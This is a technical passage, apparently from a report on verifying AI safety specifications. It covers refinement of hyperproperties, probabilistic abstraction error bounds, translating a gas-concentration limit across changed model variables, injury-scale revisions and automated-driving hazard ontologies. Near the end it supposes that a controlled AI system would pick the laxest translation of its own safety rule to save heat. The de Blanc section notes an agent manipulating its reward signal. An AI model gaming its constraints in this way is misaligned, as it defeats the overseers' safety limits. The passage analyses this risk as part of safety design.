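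Clarkson and Schneider call a property of a whole set of trajectories a *hyperproperty*. Formally, it is a set of sets of trajectories, containing each system that the policy allows. They show that refinement is safe exactly for those hyperproperties *H* that are closed under subsets:

if *T* is in *H* and *T*′ is a subset of *T*, then *T*′ is in *H*

A limit on an average, like a secrecy requirement, can hold in a coarse model and fail in a more detailed one. Suppose a policy requires shutdown to take at most 2 seconds on average over all trajectories. The coarse model has two trajectories, with shutdown times of 1 and 3 seconds, so it satisfies the policy. If the detailed model keeps only the slower trajectory, the average rises to 3 seconds and violates the policy. A limit of 3 seconds on every trajectory would still hold in the detailed model.

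Some hyperproperties do survive, such as *observational determinism*, a strict form of secrecy under which anything the public can see must depend only on public information. The program with three possible outputs already violates it, so a verifier would reject the program before anyone refined it. More generally, a hyperproperty survives if every violation shows up in a finite set of partial trajectories. If two trajectories are always enough to show a violation, a verifier can run two copies of the system side by side and check an ordinary "never bad" property of the pair.

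*Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025) describes HyperLTL, a temporal logic that can compare trajectories using the quantifiers "for all trajectories" and "there is a trajectory". When refinement removes trajectories, a true formula that uses only "for all" stays true. A formula of the form "for every trajectory there is another such that …" can become false, because that second trajectory may be among those removed.

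Engineers can also restrict the choices that the coarse model leaves open. *Generalized Security-Preserving Refinement for Concurrent Systems* (2025) forbids unresolved choices that an observer could see, and argues that this is acceptable in practice, citing the successful verification of seL4 and other operating-system software. The method does not cover timing leaks. *Verifying Probabilistic Correctness in Isabelle with pGCL* (2012) shows that fixing probabilities can also help. If the coarse program must choose its output by a fair coin toss, a version that copies the secret is no longer a valid refinement.

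### Probabilities

For a specification that limits the probability of harm, the coarse model must have the right transition probabilities as well as the right transitions. In the simplest case, all the detailed states within one coarse state have the same total probability of moving to any given other coarse state. Such a grouping is called *lumpable*, and the coarse model then gives exactly the same probabilities as the detailed one for anything expressed in coarse states.

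Suppose the vent jams with a probability of 1 in a million per minute when its motor is cool and 3 in a million when it is hot. A coarse model with only the states "working" and "jammed" is not lumpable, because the probability of jamming depends on whether the working motor is cool or hot. Engineers might use the middle value of 2 in a million and allow for the error.

Bian and Abate (2017), in *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence*, show how large the allowance must be. Two states are ε-*bisimilar* if they look the same and each can match any move of the other with a probability at most ε lower, ending in states that are again related in this way. For any property that depends only on the next *k* steps, the probabilities from the two states then differ by at most:

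1 − (1 − ε)^*k*, which is at most *k*ε

This bound is tight. For the vent, ε is 1 in a million. The coarse model puts the probability of a jam during a ten-hour shift (600 steps) at about 0.0012, and the error bound is 0.0006, so the true probability is at most 0.0018. Over a year of continuous operation, the predicted probability is about 0.65 and the error bound is 0.41. Their sum is above 1, so it gives no useful upper limit on the true probability.

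The error bound has the same form as the allowance that Dalrymple and colleagues make for a world model that may be wrong. But ε here measures the difference between two models, so engineers can calculate it. For a finite model with *n* states, the calculation takes time proportional to at most *n*⁷, so doubling the number of states can multiply the time by 128. Bian and Abate warn that under a looser definition of closeness used elsewhere, the error in the probability of reaching a state can grow to 1 in two steps, however small ε is. *Sound approximate and asymptotic probabilistic bisimulations for PCTL* (2021) proves a related result for formulas of a probabilistic temporal logic, again with an error that grows linearly with the number of steps.

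An *interval model* avoids adding a separate error. It gives the working vent's probability of jamming as a range, from 1 to 3 in a million, and the verifier uses the worst value at each step. The resulting upper bound also holds in the detailed model, by induction on the number of steps left. If the bound holds for *n* remaining steps, it also holds for *n* + 1, because the detailed model moves between coarse states with probabilities inside the intervals, and the bound already allows for the worst of these. For the vent, the bound is again 0.0018 for a shift, but for a year it is 0.79, which is a poor guarantee but still below 1.

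Dalrymple and colleagues' formula does not obviously cover interval models, because *g* returns a single distribution. If each detailed state has only one coarse state, and ⪯ means that one set of distributions contains another, the two sides of the formula must be equal, so the abstraction has to be lumpable. To allow extra behaviour, engineers can let several coarse states represent one detailed state, or let *g* return a set of distributions, as the formal definition of a world model does.

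### Interventions

Two models can both correctly predict every trajectory that occurs but differ on what would happen under an intervention. Suppose the workshop controller switches itself off at six every evening, and the operator always presses the stop button at that moment, but the button's wire is broken. A coarse model in which the button switches the controller off predicts every day correctly. Carey and Everitt's obedience condition concerns what happens when the stop request is set from outside. If somebody made the operator press the button at noon, the controller would stop in the coarse model but keep running in the workshop.

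Engineers can avoid this mistake by making "press the button" an available action in every state of both models. Ordinary soundness then covers the press at noon. Definitions of harm need more than ordinary soundness, because they depend on what would have happened if almost any variable had been different.

Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, two of the researchers behind the causal definition of harm, study when one causal model is a faithful summary of another. They start from an earlier definition, the *exact transformation*. It uses the map α from detailed to coarse states and a second map ω from detailed to coarse interventions. For every allowed intervention *i*, two routes must lead to the same probabilities:

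α(detailed outcomes after *i*) = coarse outcomes after ω(*i*)

In their example, 99 people vote, and two advertisements may influence them. The coarse model replaces the individual votes with totals for three groups of 33, where the members of each group respond to the advertisements in the same way. Interventions on the advertisements carry over exactly to the coarse model. But an intervention that makes voter 3 vote in favour has no clear counterpart, because the coarse model has no variable for that voter.

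The workshop's average concentration has the opposite problem. "Set *c* to 10 ppm" is an unambiguous intervention in the coarse model, but in the detailed model it could mean clearing the air at the workbench or in an empty corner. Only the first would help a worker at the workbench. A claim such as "the worker would have been unharmed if *c* had been 10 ppm" therefore has no definite truth value until the engineers say which zones change.

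Beckers and Halpern consider exact transformations too permissive, because a convenient choice of probabilities or of ω, the map between interventions, can hide real differences between the models. They propose a series of stricter definitions. In *constructive abstraction*, which they expect to be the most useful, each coarse variable summarises a separate group of detailed variables, and the map between states determines ω.

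### Abstractions of physics and of learned models

At Level 4 of the scale of world models, engineers would prove that their model is a sound abstraction of the laws of physics. Dalrymple and colleagues call this approach very ambitious. They don't see the incompleteness of physics as an objection, because current theories appear to be fully accurate in some domains and the specification could require the system to stay within those domains. They see the immense amount of computation as the main obstacle. To reduce it, they suggest building the proof in layers, much as scientists describe fluids as made of molecules and molecules as made of atoms.

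Layers of abstraction combine well in principle. If one model is a sound abstraction of a second, and the second of a third, then the first is a sound abstraction of the third. With approximate bisimulation, the layers' errors add up.

The workshop's 100 cubic metres of air contain about 2.5 × 10²⁷ molecules, and the laws of motion allow trajectories in which the carbon monoxide gathers at the workbench by itself. A model that allows every behaviour the laws allow therefore cannot assume that the gas always mixes evenly. It could give the gathering a negligible probability, but this requires a distribution over the molecules' starting positions. The laws do not supply that distribution, the size of the leak or the position of the furniture.

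Large verified systems such as the seL4 kernel give only indirect support for this plan. Their proofs relate one engineering description to another, and the most detailed description is still a model of a program on an idealised processor. They show that abstraction can work for real software, but not that anyone can derive an engineering description from physics.

Recent work on world models learned from data aims to produce the coarse model and a measure of its error together. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that keep improving a predictive model while building a symbolic abstraction of it for a verifier to analyse. It cites earlier research in which agents learned world models with measurable abstraction error, but its own contribution is a research agenda.

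*Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) describes how a verifier can allow for such an error by proving a stricter specification in the coarse model. For example, if the coarse concentration never differs from the detailed one by more than 2 ppm, a proof of "*c* ≤ 33" in the coarse model establishes "*c* ≤ 35" in the detailed one. Abstractions of large models take a great deal of computation to construct, and the paper presents learning them as a way to reduce it.

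The word "never" in that example is hard to justify from data. The error bounds above require ε to hold for every pair of related states, including states that no training run reached. An error measured while one controller kept the workshop below 20 ppm is weak evidence of the error under a new controller that lets the gas reach 34 ppm. The detailed model may also be a learned simulator with errors of its own. If it has no variable for solvent fumes, even a sound abstraction of it will lack one.

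## Rewriting a specification when variables are split, merged or redefined

When engineers replace a model, the safety specification still refers to the old model's variables. *Specification translation* means rewriting the specification for a model with different variables. In *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, Pärnpuu (2016) argues that changing a model's variables raises several separate problems, which need different methods. For a single variable like the workshop's *c*, the three changes that matter most are splitting it into several variables, merging it with others, and keeping its name but changing its definition.

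### Splitting a variable

Suppose the engineers divide the workshop into two zones. Let *c*₁ be the concentration in the 5 cubic metres around the workbench and *c*₂ the concentration in the other 95. The old average *c* equals 0.05*c*₁ + 0.95*c*₂, and substituting this into the old specification gives:

always (if *o* then 0.05*c*₁ + 0.95*c*₂ ≤ 35)

If the rest of the room is clean, this rule allows 700 ppm at the workbench, because 0.05 × 700 = 35. The engineers could instead apply the limit to each zone, or only to zones with somebody in them. The table compares the three translations on four states, each with one worker in the room.

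| State | Average at most 35 | Each zone at most 35 | Occupied zone at most 35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 ppm in both zones, worker at the bench | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| 700 ppm at the bench, 0 elsewhere, worker at the bench | Holds | Fails | Fails |
| 100 ppm at the bench, 10 elsewhere, worker elsewhere | Holds | Fails | Holds |
| 10 ppm at the bench, 40 elsewhere, worker at the bench | Fails | Fails | Holds |

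The old formula gives the engineers no reason to prefer one translation. All three agree whenever the two zones have the same concentration, and in the old model the gas always mixed evenly. They differ only on states that the old model could not represent, so its author never had to decide whether those states were acceptable.

The reason for the limit is a better guide to rewriting the specification than the formula is. The 35 ppm figure comes from a limit on workers' exposure, so it supports the occupied-zone rule. But that rule needs a separate occupancy variable for each zone, which a detector that covers the whole room cannot supply.

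The occupied-zone rule may also give the controller less freedom than it appears to. If the world model lets people enter or change zones at any moment, either zone could be occupied at the next time step, so a controller can satisfy the rule on every trajectory only by keeping both zones within the limit at all times. The verifier would then approve the same controllers under the each-zone rule, even though the two rules differ on individual states.

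The strictest translation is safe but may be impractical. Suppose the heater stands beside the bench and leaks 1 litre a minute. To hold the bench zone at 35 ppm, about 28.6 cubic metres of clean air would have to flow through it every minute. The open vent supplies 33.3 cubic metres a minute to the whole room, so about 86 per cent of the incoming air would have to pass the bench.

### Merging variables

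Suppose the specification limits the gas in each zone to 35 ppm, and the engineers merge the zone variables into one average to speed up verification. The average can stay below 35 ppm while one zone exceeds it, so no rule about the average is equivalent to the original.

The engineers can therefore state only the stricter, cautious rule described earlier, with a limit of 1.75 ppm, or the laxer, permissive one, with a limit of 35 ppm. A compromise at 10 ppm rejects a harmless room with 20 ppm throughout and accepts a dangerous one with 200 ppm at the bench.

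*Logic and Categories As Tools For Building Theories* (2012) gives a general form of these rules. Let *f* be an abstraction map from a set *X* of detailed states to a set *Y* of coarse states, and let *S* be a subset of *X* and *T* a subset of *Y*.

- *Substitution*, *f*⁻¹(*T*), gives the detailed states whose coarse state is in *T*.
- *Some*, ∃*f*(*S*), gives the coarse states that represent at least one state in *S*.
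- *All*, ∀*f*(*S*), gives the coarse states that represent only states in *S*.

Two laws connect them:

∃*f*(*S*) ⊆ *T* exactly when *S* ⊆ *f*⁻¹(*T*)

*f*⁻¹(*T*) ⊆ *S* exactly when *T* ⊆ ∀*f*(*S*)

*Category theory for scientists (Old version)* (2013) illustrates the operations by sorting whole numbers into even and odd. For the set {1, 2, 4}, "some" gives both labels, while "all" gives neither because the set lacks most of the even numbers and most of the odd ones.

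In the workshop, let *S* be the set of states in which both zones are within the limit. Obeying the coarse rule *T* guarantees the detailed rule *S* when *f*⁻¹(*T*) ⊆ *S*. By the second law, this happens exactly when *T* contains no average above 1.75 ppm, so 1.75 ppm is the highest limit on the average that guarantees the detailed rule. By the first law, 35 ppm is the tightest limit on the average that never rejects an acceptable room.

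### Redefining a variable

Suppose the engineers keep the name *c* but redefine it as the mean of the last 15 one-minute readings. The formula "always (if *o* then *c* ≤ 35)" still type-checks unedited, but it now permits higher gas concentrations. At the largest leak with the vent shut, the last 15 readings can be five zeros followed by 7.5, 17.5 and so on up to 97.5 ppm. Their mean is 35, so the formula is true while a worker breathes air at 97.5 ppm. The mean can also be 35 when the current concentration is about 1 ppm, if the leak has stopped and the vent has been open for a while.

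After a split, each new state determines the old one, and after a merge, each old state determines the new one. Here no state-by-state map exists in either direction, because the same mean can occur with many current concentrations, and the same current concentration with many means.

The engineers can do better with whole histories. If *m* is the new mean and *c* the old concentration, then:

15 × (*m* now − *m* one minute ago) = *c* now − *c* 15 minutes ago

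Anyone who knows the first 15 readings can use this equation to recover every later one and translate the old formula exactly. But the calculation multiplies errors in the means by 15, and the errors accumulate. If the new model records only one mean every quarter of an hour, the individual readings are lost and the engineers again have to choose a stricter or laxer rule. Since the gas rises by at most 10 ppm a minute, a reading above 35 must follow readings above 25, 15 and 5. These four readings add up to more than 80, so a limit of 80/15, or about 5.3 ppm, on the mean is strict enough.

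### De Blanc's method

Peter de Blanc proposed an automatic method of translation in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). In the paper, an AI agent's goal is a utility function *U* that scores each state of its old ontology *O*₀. The agent then adopts a more accurate ontology *O*₁, in which *U* is undefined. For example, programmers might give an agent the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, and define temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to quantum physics, its new model may contain no atoms.

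Defining the goal by the agent's sensor inputs avoids the problem, because the set of possible inputs stays the same. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because people care about what happens in the environment, and a reward signal is only a proxy that the agent may manipulate.

His method instead looks for a map φ from new states to old ones. The translated utility function is the composition *U* ∘ φ, which converts a new state into an old one and scores it with the old utility function *U*. The map may return a probability distribution over old states, in which case the new score is the average of those states' old scores, weighted by probability.

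The method applies to models with finitely many hidden states. For each action *x*, a matrix *T*ˣ gives the probabilities of moving between states, and a matrix *A* gives the probability of each observation in each state. De Blanc also uses a map φ⁻¹ from old states to new ones, which need not be a true inverse of φ. He wants either model to be able to simulate the other, as in bisimulation:

- φ⁻¹*T*₀ˣφ should be close to *T*₁ˣ. Translating a new state into an old one, taking a step in the old model and translating back should give nearly the same result as taking the step in the new model.
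- φ*T*₁ˣφ⁻¹ should be close to *T*₀ˣ, for the same reason in the other direction.
- *A*₀φ should be close to *A*₁, and *A*₁φ⁻¹ to *A*₀, so that the models predict similar observations.

To measure closeness he uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For a true distribution *p* and an approximation *q*, it is the sum of *p* log(*p*/*q*) over all outcomes, and it is zero only when the two are identical. Write *D* for the total over the columns of two matrices. The program looks for the maps that minimise:

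Σ over *x* of [*D*(*T*₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹*T*₀ˣφ) + *D*(*T*₀ˣ ‖ φ*T*₁ˣφ⁻¹)] + *D*(*A*₁ ‖ *A*₀φ) + *D*(*A*₀ ‖ *A*₁φ⁻¹)

The paper's displayed formula has an extra map in each of the last two terms, which makes the matrix sizes incompatible, so the version above follows the paper's prose explanation instead.

De Blanc tested the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or at neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. The program found this map φ, in which each column shows how one new square translates into old ones:

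| | New square 1 | New square 2 | New square 3 | New square 4 | New square 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old square 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old square 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old square 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old square 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The new middle square maps almost equally to old squares 2 and 3. The old utility was 1 at the right end and 0 elsewhere, so the new utility is 1 on new square 5 and 0 on the others. The agent should still go to the right end, as most people would expect.

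The result would have been less clear if the old goal had been square 3, in the middle of the corridor. The new scores would then be 0.496 for the middle square and 1 for the square to its right. A safety specification that forbade old square 3 would have the same problem. A predicate has to be either true or false, so somebody would have to decide whether a score of 0.496 makes the middle square forbidden.

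The evidence for the method is slight, since the matrix is the best of ten runs on this one toy case. Each run used hill-climbing, making small improvements from random starting values, and the runs ended in several different local optima. De Blanc observes that translating a state to the other model and back nearly recovers it. This works well at the ends of the corridor, but the new model's middle square returns to itself with a probability of only 0.276.

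He calls the method ad hoc and says it is computationally intractable for large ontologies. He leaves open how to handle new sensors or motors, time steps of different sizes, continuous quantities, and larger models with internal structure. The 15-minute mean involves two of these difficulties, since concentration is continuous and the mean covers a longer period than a single reading.

The method also uses only the models' predictions, which do not show what matters to people. If φ maps each pair of zone concentrations to its average, applying the old limit to that average gives the rule that allows 700 ppm at the workbench.

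### Institutions

Logicians have an exact account of translation between vocabularies. In *Institutions*, Goguen and Burstall responded to a "population explosion" of logical systems in computing, where each theorem prover tended to have its own. An *institution* is a general description of a logical system. It has *signatures*, which are vocabularies of symbols, and each signature has a set of sentences, a collection of models, and a relation that determines which sentences are true in which models.

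The main requirement concerns a translation σ from an old signature to a new one. For every old sentence *e* and every new model *M*:

σ(*e*) is true in *M* exactly when *e* is true in *M* as described in the old vocabulary

In other words, truth does not change when the notation does. If a translation may replace a symbol with an expression, all three rules for the two zones meet this requirement:

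- Replacing *c* with 0.05*c*₁ + 0.95*c*₂ gives the average rule.
- Replacing *c* with the larger of *c*₁ and *c*₂ gives the each-zone rule.
- Replacing *c* with the highest concentration in any occupied zone gives the occupied-zone rule.

The requirement rules out mistakes in rewriting the formula once the engineers have decided what *c* stands for in the new model, but it does not help them decide.

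Meeting the requirement also does not make the old proof valid for the new model. In the two-zone workshop, the vent might draw most of its air from the clean zone while gas builds up at the bench. The average could then rise above the 30 ppm that the old model allowed, even with a perfect translation of the formula. Institutions deal mainly with truth in models, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Institution Theory* notes that logicians who focus on proofs have long criticised this emphasis.

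### Moving data between schemas

Engineers also have to convert the records they collected under the old model. Spivak (2010), in *Functorial Data Migration*, describes a database schema as a *category*, which here means a network of tables connected by columns, together with equations between paths through the network. A translation *F* from schema *C* to schema *D* gives three ways to move data:

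- Δ (delta) moves data backwards, from *D* to *C*. It corresponds to substitution.
- Σ (sigma) moves data forwards and combines tables by union. It corresponds to "some".
- Π (pi) moves data forwards and combines tables by matching their rows. It corresponds to "all".

In Spivak's example, schema *C* has one table with names and social security numbers and another with names and salaries. Schema *D* has a single table with all of these columns. The first table in *C* lists three people and the second lists four, and two people appear in both. Π produces a table with only those two people, because only their records are complete. Σ keeps all seven rows and fills each gap with a placeholder, such as "the salary of row T1-001". Δ takes a complete table in *D* and splits it into the two smaller ones.

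The difference between Π and Σ can matter for safety records. Suppose the workshop has one log of gas readings by zone and another of workers' positions. If a sensor failed while somebody was at the bench, Π leaves that period out of the combined table, so a check for violations finds none in that period. Σ keeps the period and marks the concentration as unknown.

The equations in a schema can also reveal that a variable has been redefined. A landline's area code identifies the region where the phone is, so a schema can declare that the two always match. If the database switches to mobile phones, the columns may look the same, but the equation no longer holds. Spivak wants schemas to include such equations because designers often leave their enforcement to other software.

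### A revised scale of injury

Doctors redefined a harm variable when they revised the Abbreviated Injury Scale (AIS), whose six grades car makers use in their risk curves. The 2005 version split some of the 1998 version's injury codes, merged others and changed the grades of many more. The number of codes rose from 1,341 to almost 2,000.

Hospitals calculate a patient's Injury Severity Score by adding the squares of the highest grades in the three most severely injured parts of the body. A score above 15 commonly counts as "major trauma". In the 1998 version of the grading scale, a small subdural haematoma (bleeding between the brain and the skull) had grade 4, so a patient with no other injury scored 4² = 16 and counted as major trauma. The newer version splits this code by thickness and gives grade 3 to haematomas under 6 millimetres, so the same patient may now score 3² = 9 and fall below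 the threshold.

Palmer and Franklyn (2011), in *Assessment of the effects and limitations*, converted the records of 32,134 patients in the Australian state of Victoria from the 1998 version to the 2008 one. The number of patients with a score above 15 fell by 30 per cent, from 12,819 to 8,938. Victoria also counts patients as major trauma if they die, need urgent surgery or spend more than a day on a ventilator in intensive care. Under this wider definition, the number of major trauma patients fell by 17 per cent.

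About 4.5 per cent of the old codes had moved to a lower grade, but they covered almost 13 per cent of the recorded injuries. The most common code in the registry, for a type of bleeding around the brain, moved from grade 3 to a lower grade. A car maker's risk curve for "head injury of grade 3 or higher" therefore describes different injuries depending on which version of the scale its data used.

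In *Impact of Adapting the Abbreviated Injury Scale (AIS)-2005 from AIS-1998*, Hsu, Wu and colleagues (2019) had specialists code 7,520 patients at a hospital in Taiwan under both versions, which avoided the uncertainty of converting codes. The number of patients with major trauma fell from 1,276 under AIS-1998 to 733 under AIS-2005. The group's death rate rose from 9.1 to 15.4 per cent, because most of the patients no longer included had survived. A specification requiring this rate to stay below 10 per cent would have been satisfied under AIS-1998 but violated under AIS-2005, even though the patients and their care were the same.

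**How well conversion works.** The scale's developers supplied a map from old codes to new ones, but it omitted 153 old codes. In Victoria, a third of patients had at least one injury that Palmer and Franklyn could not convert. The developers seem to have left out most of these codes to keep the map simple, since it usually listed only one old code for each new one.

For *Development and validation of a complementary map* (2011), Palmer, Franklyn and colleagues asked five experienced coders to fill the gaps. The coders proposed equivalents separately and discussed their differences over three rounds. The team tested the result on 109 patients whose injuries already had codes in both versions.

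| Method | Patients with the same score as under direct coding in the new version |
|---|---|
| Old codes without conversion | 50 of 109 |
| Developers' map | 64 of 109 |
| Developers' map with the panel's additions | 89 of 109 |
| The same, with coders' written notes | 92 of 109 |

The notes helped because they sometimes contained the detail that a split required, such as "5 mm" for a haematoma. Some of the remaining differences may exist because two people can code the same injury differently. The panel aimed to match severity grades rather than exact descriptions, so the converted data suit comparisons between groups of patients better than research on particular injuries.

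Even a version number may not fully identify a variable. *Differences and discrepancies between 2005 and 2008 Abbreviated Injury Scale versions* lists 31 new or changed codes and compares how they appear in nine dictionaries and data sources.

**Fitting a new threshold.** Hospitals can also keep the codes as they are and change the threshold. *The definition of major trauma using different revisions* (Van Ditshuizen, Sewalt and colleagues, 2021) covers 37,777 patients in the south-west of the Netherlands, where hospitals switched from the 1998 version to the 2008 one in 2015. The death rate among patients scoring 16 or more rose from 13.1 per cent before the switch to 20.0 per cent after it. With the threshold lowered to 11, the death rate after the switch was 12.9 per cent, and the rate of admission to intensive care was almost exactly the same as before the switch.

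The choice of threshold affected a national measure of quality, the share of major trauma patients who go directly to a specialist centre. This share appeared to rise from 56 to 70 per cent when the threshold was kept at 16, but it was 54 per cent with the fitted threshold, so the apparent improvement came from the new definition.

A fitted threshold preserves only the outcomes it was fitted to, so two groups with equal death rates may still have different rates of lasting disability. The threshold also depends on which injuries the data include. When Van Ditshuizen and colleagues added injuries such as drowning and suffocation, which the 1998 version had lacked, the matching threshold rose to 13.

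### Who decides between translations

In de Blanc's proposal, a programmer writes the utility function for one ontology, and an algorithm translates it to all the others before anyone switches the agent on. The translation covers only ontologies that the programmer has foreseen. The programmer and the algorithm must also determine, for example, whether 700 ppm at an empty workbench is acceptable.

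Expert panels suit questions that depend on technical knowledge. The injury coders wrote down the principles behind their choices, so outsiders can check and dispute them. They also admitted that their all-Australian panel might represent only a narrow part of their profession. Fitting to outcomes leaves less to the experts' judgement, but somebody still has to choose the outcomes. It also requires data on people who have suffered the harm, so it is poorly suited to rules against rare disasters.

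Ammann wants the people affected by a specification to deliberate over it, and proposes research on bargaining methods for combining their preferences when those preferences are only partly known. In the workshop, both the person who works at the bench and the owner who pays for heating would have a say. Ammann also proposes storing models in a system that keeps every version. When two versions conflict, the system would identify the constraint that combining them would violate, so that people could discuss the substance instead of comparing lines of text.

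These approaches can be combined. After a computer finds states where two translations disagree, experts can explain what would happen to a worker in those states, and the affected people can decide which states are acceptable. Until they decide, the controller can follow all the candidate rules. For the two zones, this means following the each-zone rule, which implies the other two but requires a lot of air at the bench. The AI system under control should not choose the translation, because a system trained to save heat would have an incentive to choose the laxest one.

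Palmer and colleagues advise registries to keep the original injury codes even after converting them. For the workshop, the engineers should similarly keep the old specification, the minute-by-minute readings and the reason for the 35 ppm limit. If the first translation is wrong, they will need all three to write a better one.

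## Shared vocabularies of scenarios and hazards in automated driving

Automated driving has probably gone further than any other field in agreeing on what a safety model must contain. An automated car encounters many kinds of objects, several companies build its parts, and regulators must judge evidence from all of them. If one supplier counts a person on a scooter as a pedestrian and another does not, nobody can combine their error rates. Engineers have therefore written shared vocabularies for streets, the conditions a car can handle, and the situations that make driving dangerous.

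### Streets, operating conditions and scenarios

Scholtes, Westhofen and colleagues (2020), in *6-Layer Model for a Structured Description and Categorization of Urban Traffic*, sort the contents of a traffic scene into six layers:

| Layer | Examples |
|---|---|
| 1. Road network and traffic guidance objects | Lanes, road markings, signs, traffic lights |
| 2. Roadside structures | Buildings, trees, guardrails, street lamps |
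| 3. Temporary modifications of Layers 1 and 2 | Roadwork signs, covered markings |
| 4. Dynamic objects | Vehicles, pedestrians, animals, balls |
| 5. Environmental conditions | Rain, lighting, wind, icy roads |
| 6. Digital information | The current colour of a traffic light, messages between vehicles |

A parked van belongs to Layer 4 because it could drive off. A tree is in Layer 2 while it stands, in Layer 4 while it falls, and in Layer 3 once it lies on the road.

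The model contains only what an outside observer could physically see, so it excludes goals, traffic norms and expected behaviour. It also leaves out whether one road user can see another, because that depends on the viewpoint. Engineers have to work out such occlusions from the objects' positions.

Earlier versions of the model conflicted over road markings, which were in Layer 1 of one version and Layer 2 of the next. Two companies that used different versions could therefore report different numbers of "Layer 2 tests" for the same work. Scholtes and colleagues moved road markings back to Layer 1. The time limit for "temporary" also varies between sources. An earlier paper set it at one day, but building regulations require a special permit for temporary structures only after three months in one place, and a handbook on road markings has a category for temporary markings that last longer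 than 180 days. Scholtes and colleagues recommend deciding case by case.

The *operational design domain* is the set of conditions under which an automated vehicle is designed to drive itself. ISO 34503 (ISO, 2023) gives requirements for describing this domain, mainly for vehicles at Levels 3 and 4 of the usual scale of automation. Vehicles at both levels drive themselves within their domain, but only Level 3 requires a person to take over on request. A Level 5 vehicle could drive anywhere, so its domain would have no limits. The standard's taxonomy describes the drivable area, for example, by its type, geometry, lanes, signs, edges and surface.

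A narrow domain makes a world model easier to build. If a car never drives on ice, the model can leave ice out, but the car must then notice when the road begins to freeze. ISO therefore includes monitoring these conditions in the standard.

ASAM, an industry association, publishes the file formats OpenDRIVE, which describes the road, and OpenSCENARIO, which describes what happens on it. This division matches the six-layer model, in which Layers 1 to 3 stay fixed during a scenario and Layers 4 to 6 can change. ASAM's OpenXOntology project aims to give traffic terms a common formal meaning. It connects them to an *upper-level ontology*, a set of general concepts that many fields can share.

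### Hazards without a fault

A car can crash even though every component works as designed. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) therefore distinguishes *functional* safety, which concerns hardware failures and software bugs, from *nominal* safety, which concerns whether a fault-free system makes safe decisions. The ISO 26262 standard covered functional safety, but in 2017 no standard covered nominal safety.

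ISO 21448, published in 2022, addresses this second kind of hazard under the name "safety of the intended functionality". It covers design limits, such as a camera that misses pedestrians in low sun, and foreseeable misuse. The standard divides scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Developers make known hazardous scenarios safer by changing the design or narrowing the operational design domain. They also have to search for hazardous scenarios that nobody has listed, and no vocabulary can provide a criterion for ending that search.

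### A pedestrian behind a parked van

Suppose that a pedestrian steps into the street from behind a parked van. Westhofen, Neurohr and colleagues (2022), in *Using Ontologies for the Formalization and Recognition of Criticality for Automated Driving*, treat this as a *criticality phenomenon*, a factor associated with a higher risk to the people involved. They started from a catalogue of roughly 300 such phenomena in ordinary language and turned 16 into formal definitions. Theirs for this hazard is:

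Occluded Pedestrian ≡ Occlusion ⊓ ∃occluded.Pedestrian

Each term stands for a set of things. For example, an occluded pedestrian is defined as an occlusion in which the hidden thing is a pedestrian, and a pedestrian is defined as a human who is not driving a vehicle. The software follows these definitions until it reaches basic terms, which it must be able to observe or calculate from data.

The logic cannot do trigonometry, so a separate program calculates the occlusions:

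1. Choose the observer's viewpoint and assume that the observer can see equally far in all directions.
2. Find the leftmost and rightmost directions in which the van's outline lies.
3. Mark the area behind the van between those two directions as hidden.
4. Calculate what share of the pedestrian's outline lies in the hidden area. If it is above zero, record an occlusion.

The calculation is two-dimensional and requires only that the obstacle have some height, so it treats a box ten centimetres high as hiding a pedestrian as completely as a van does. This errs on the side of caution, as the rule for coarse models does, but it produces many false alarms.

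Some phenomena are too vague to define exactly. Westhofen and colleagues list only two sufficient conditions for "misconduct": driving at night without lights and illegally cycling over a pedestrian crossing. The software misses every other kind. For "vulnerable road user with road access", they use the condition of being within 4 metres of a lane, which is meant to include every real case but may also include others.

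To turn the formula into a test, engineers must assign values to its variables. Suppose the sensor is in the middle of the front bumper, the side of the van is 1.5 metres to the right of the sensor's path, and the pedestrian crosses 1 metre beyond the van's far end. When the bumper is 15 metres from her crossing line, the sightline past the van's far corner meets that line 1.5 × 15/14, or about 1.6 metres, to the right of the sensor's path, and she is hidden until she passes that point. If she walks at 1.5 metres a second, she is in front of a car 1.8 metres wide less than half a second later.

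Suppose the car responds after half a second and then brakes at 8 metres per second squared. At 14 metres a second (about 50 km/h), it travels 7 metres before it starts to brake and hits the pedestrian at about 8 metres a second. At 12 metres a second, it travels 6 metres before braking and 9 while braking, so it stops exactly at her line. The same category therefore contains a test that this car passes and one that it fails. A report that the car "passed the occluded pedestrian test" is of little use unless it also gives the speeds and distances.

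### What the recognition software found

Westhofen and colleagues tried their software on the inD data set, drone recordings of more than 11,500 road users at four junctions in Aachen. In one 6.6-second recording, a car approaches while parked vehicles hide a pedestrian, and the driver has to brake hard when the pedestrian appears. The software detected that the driver and pedestrian could not see each other, that their relative speed was high, and that they then came too close. It did not report strong braking, because the car's deceleration stayed just below the threshold of 4.61 metres per second squared.

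The team then analysed 16 scenarios, four from each junction, with a total length of three minutes and 361 road users. Taking one scene per second, the software reported 114,922 phenomena, or 628 per scene. At each junction, 76 to 95 per cent of the reports concerned hidden traffic infrastructure, such as a lane marking under a parked car. There were 0.3 to 1.3 reports of occluded pedestrians per road user per scene. Westhofen and colleagues acknowledge that such high counts raise doubts about how specific their definitions are.

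They also tested whether occlusions and intersecting paths tend to occur together. The table gives the number of car-pedestrian pairs in each group.

| | Occlusion | No occlusion |
|---|---|---|
| Intersecting paths | 7 | 1 |
| No intersecting paths | 846 | 532 |

The correlation is only 0.04 on a scale from −1 to 1, and it depends on eight pairs with intersecting paths. The results show that software can find formally defined hazards in real traffic data. The team did not compare the software's reports with human labels, so the results include no error rate. The software also treated the drone data as perfectly accurate, but a car's own sensors would sometimes miss the pedestrian or the van.

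### A safe following distance

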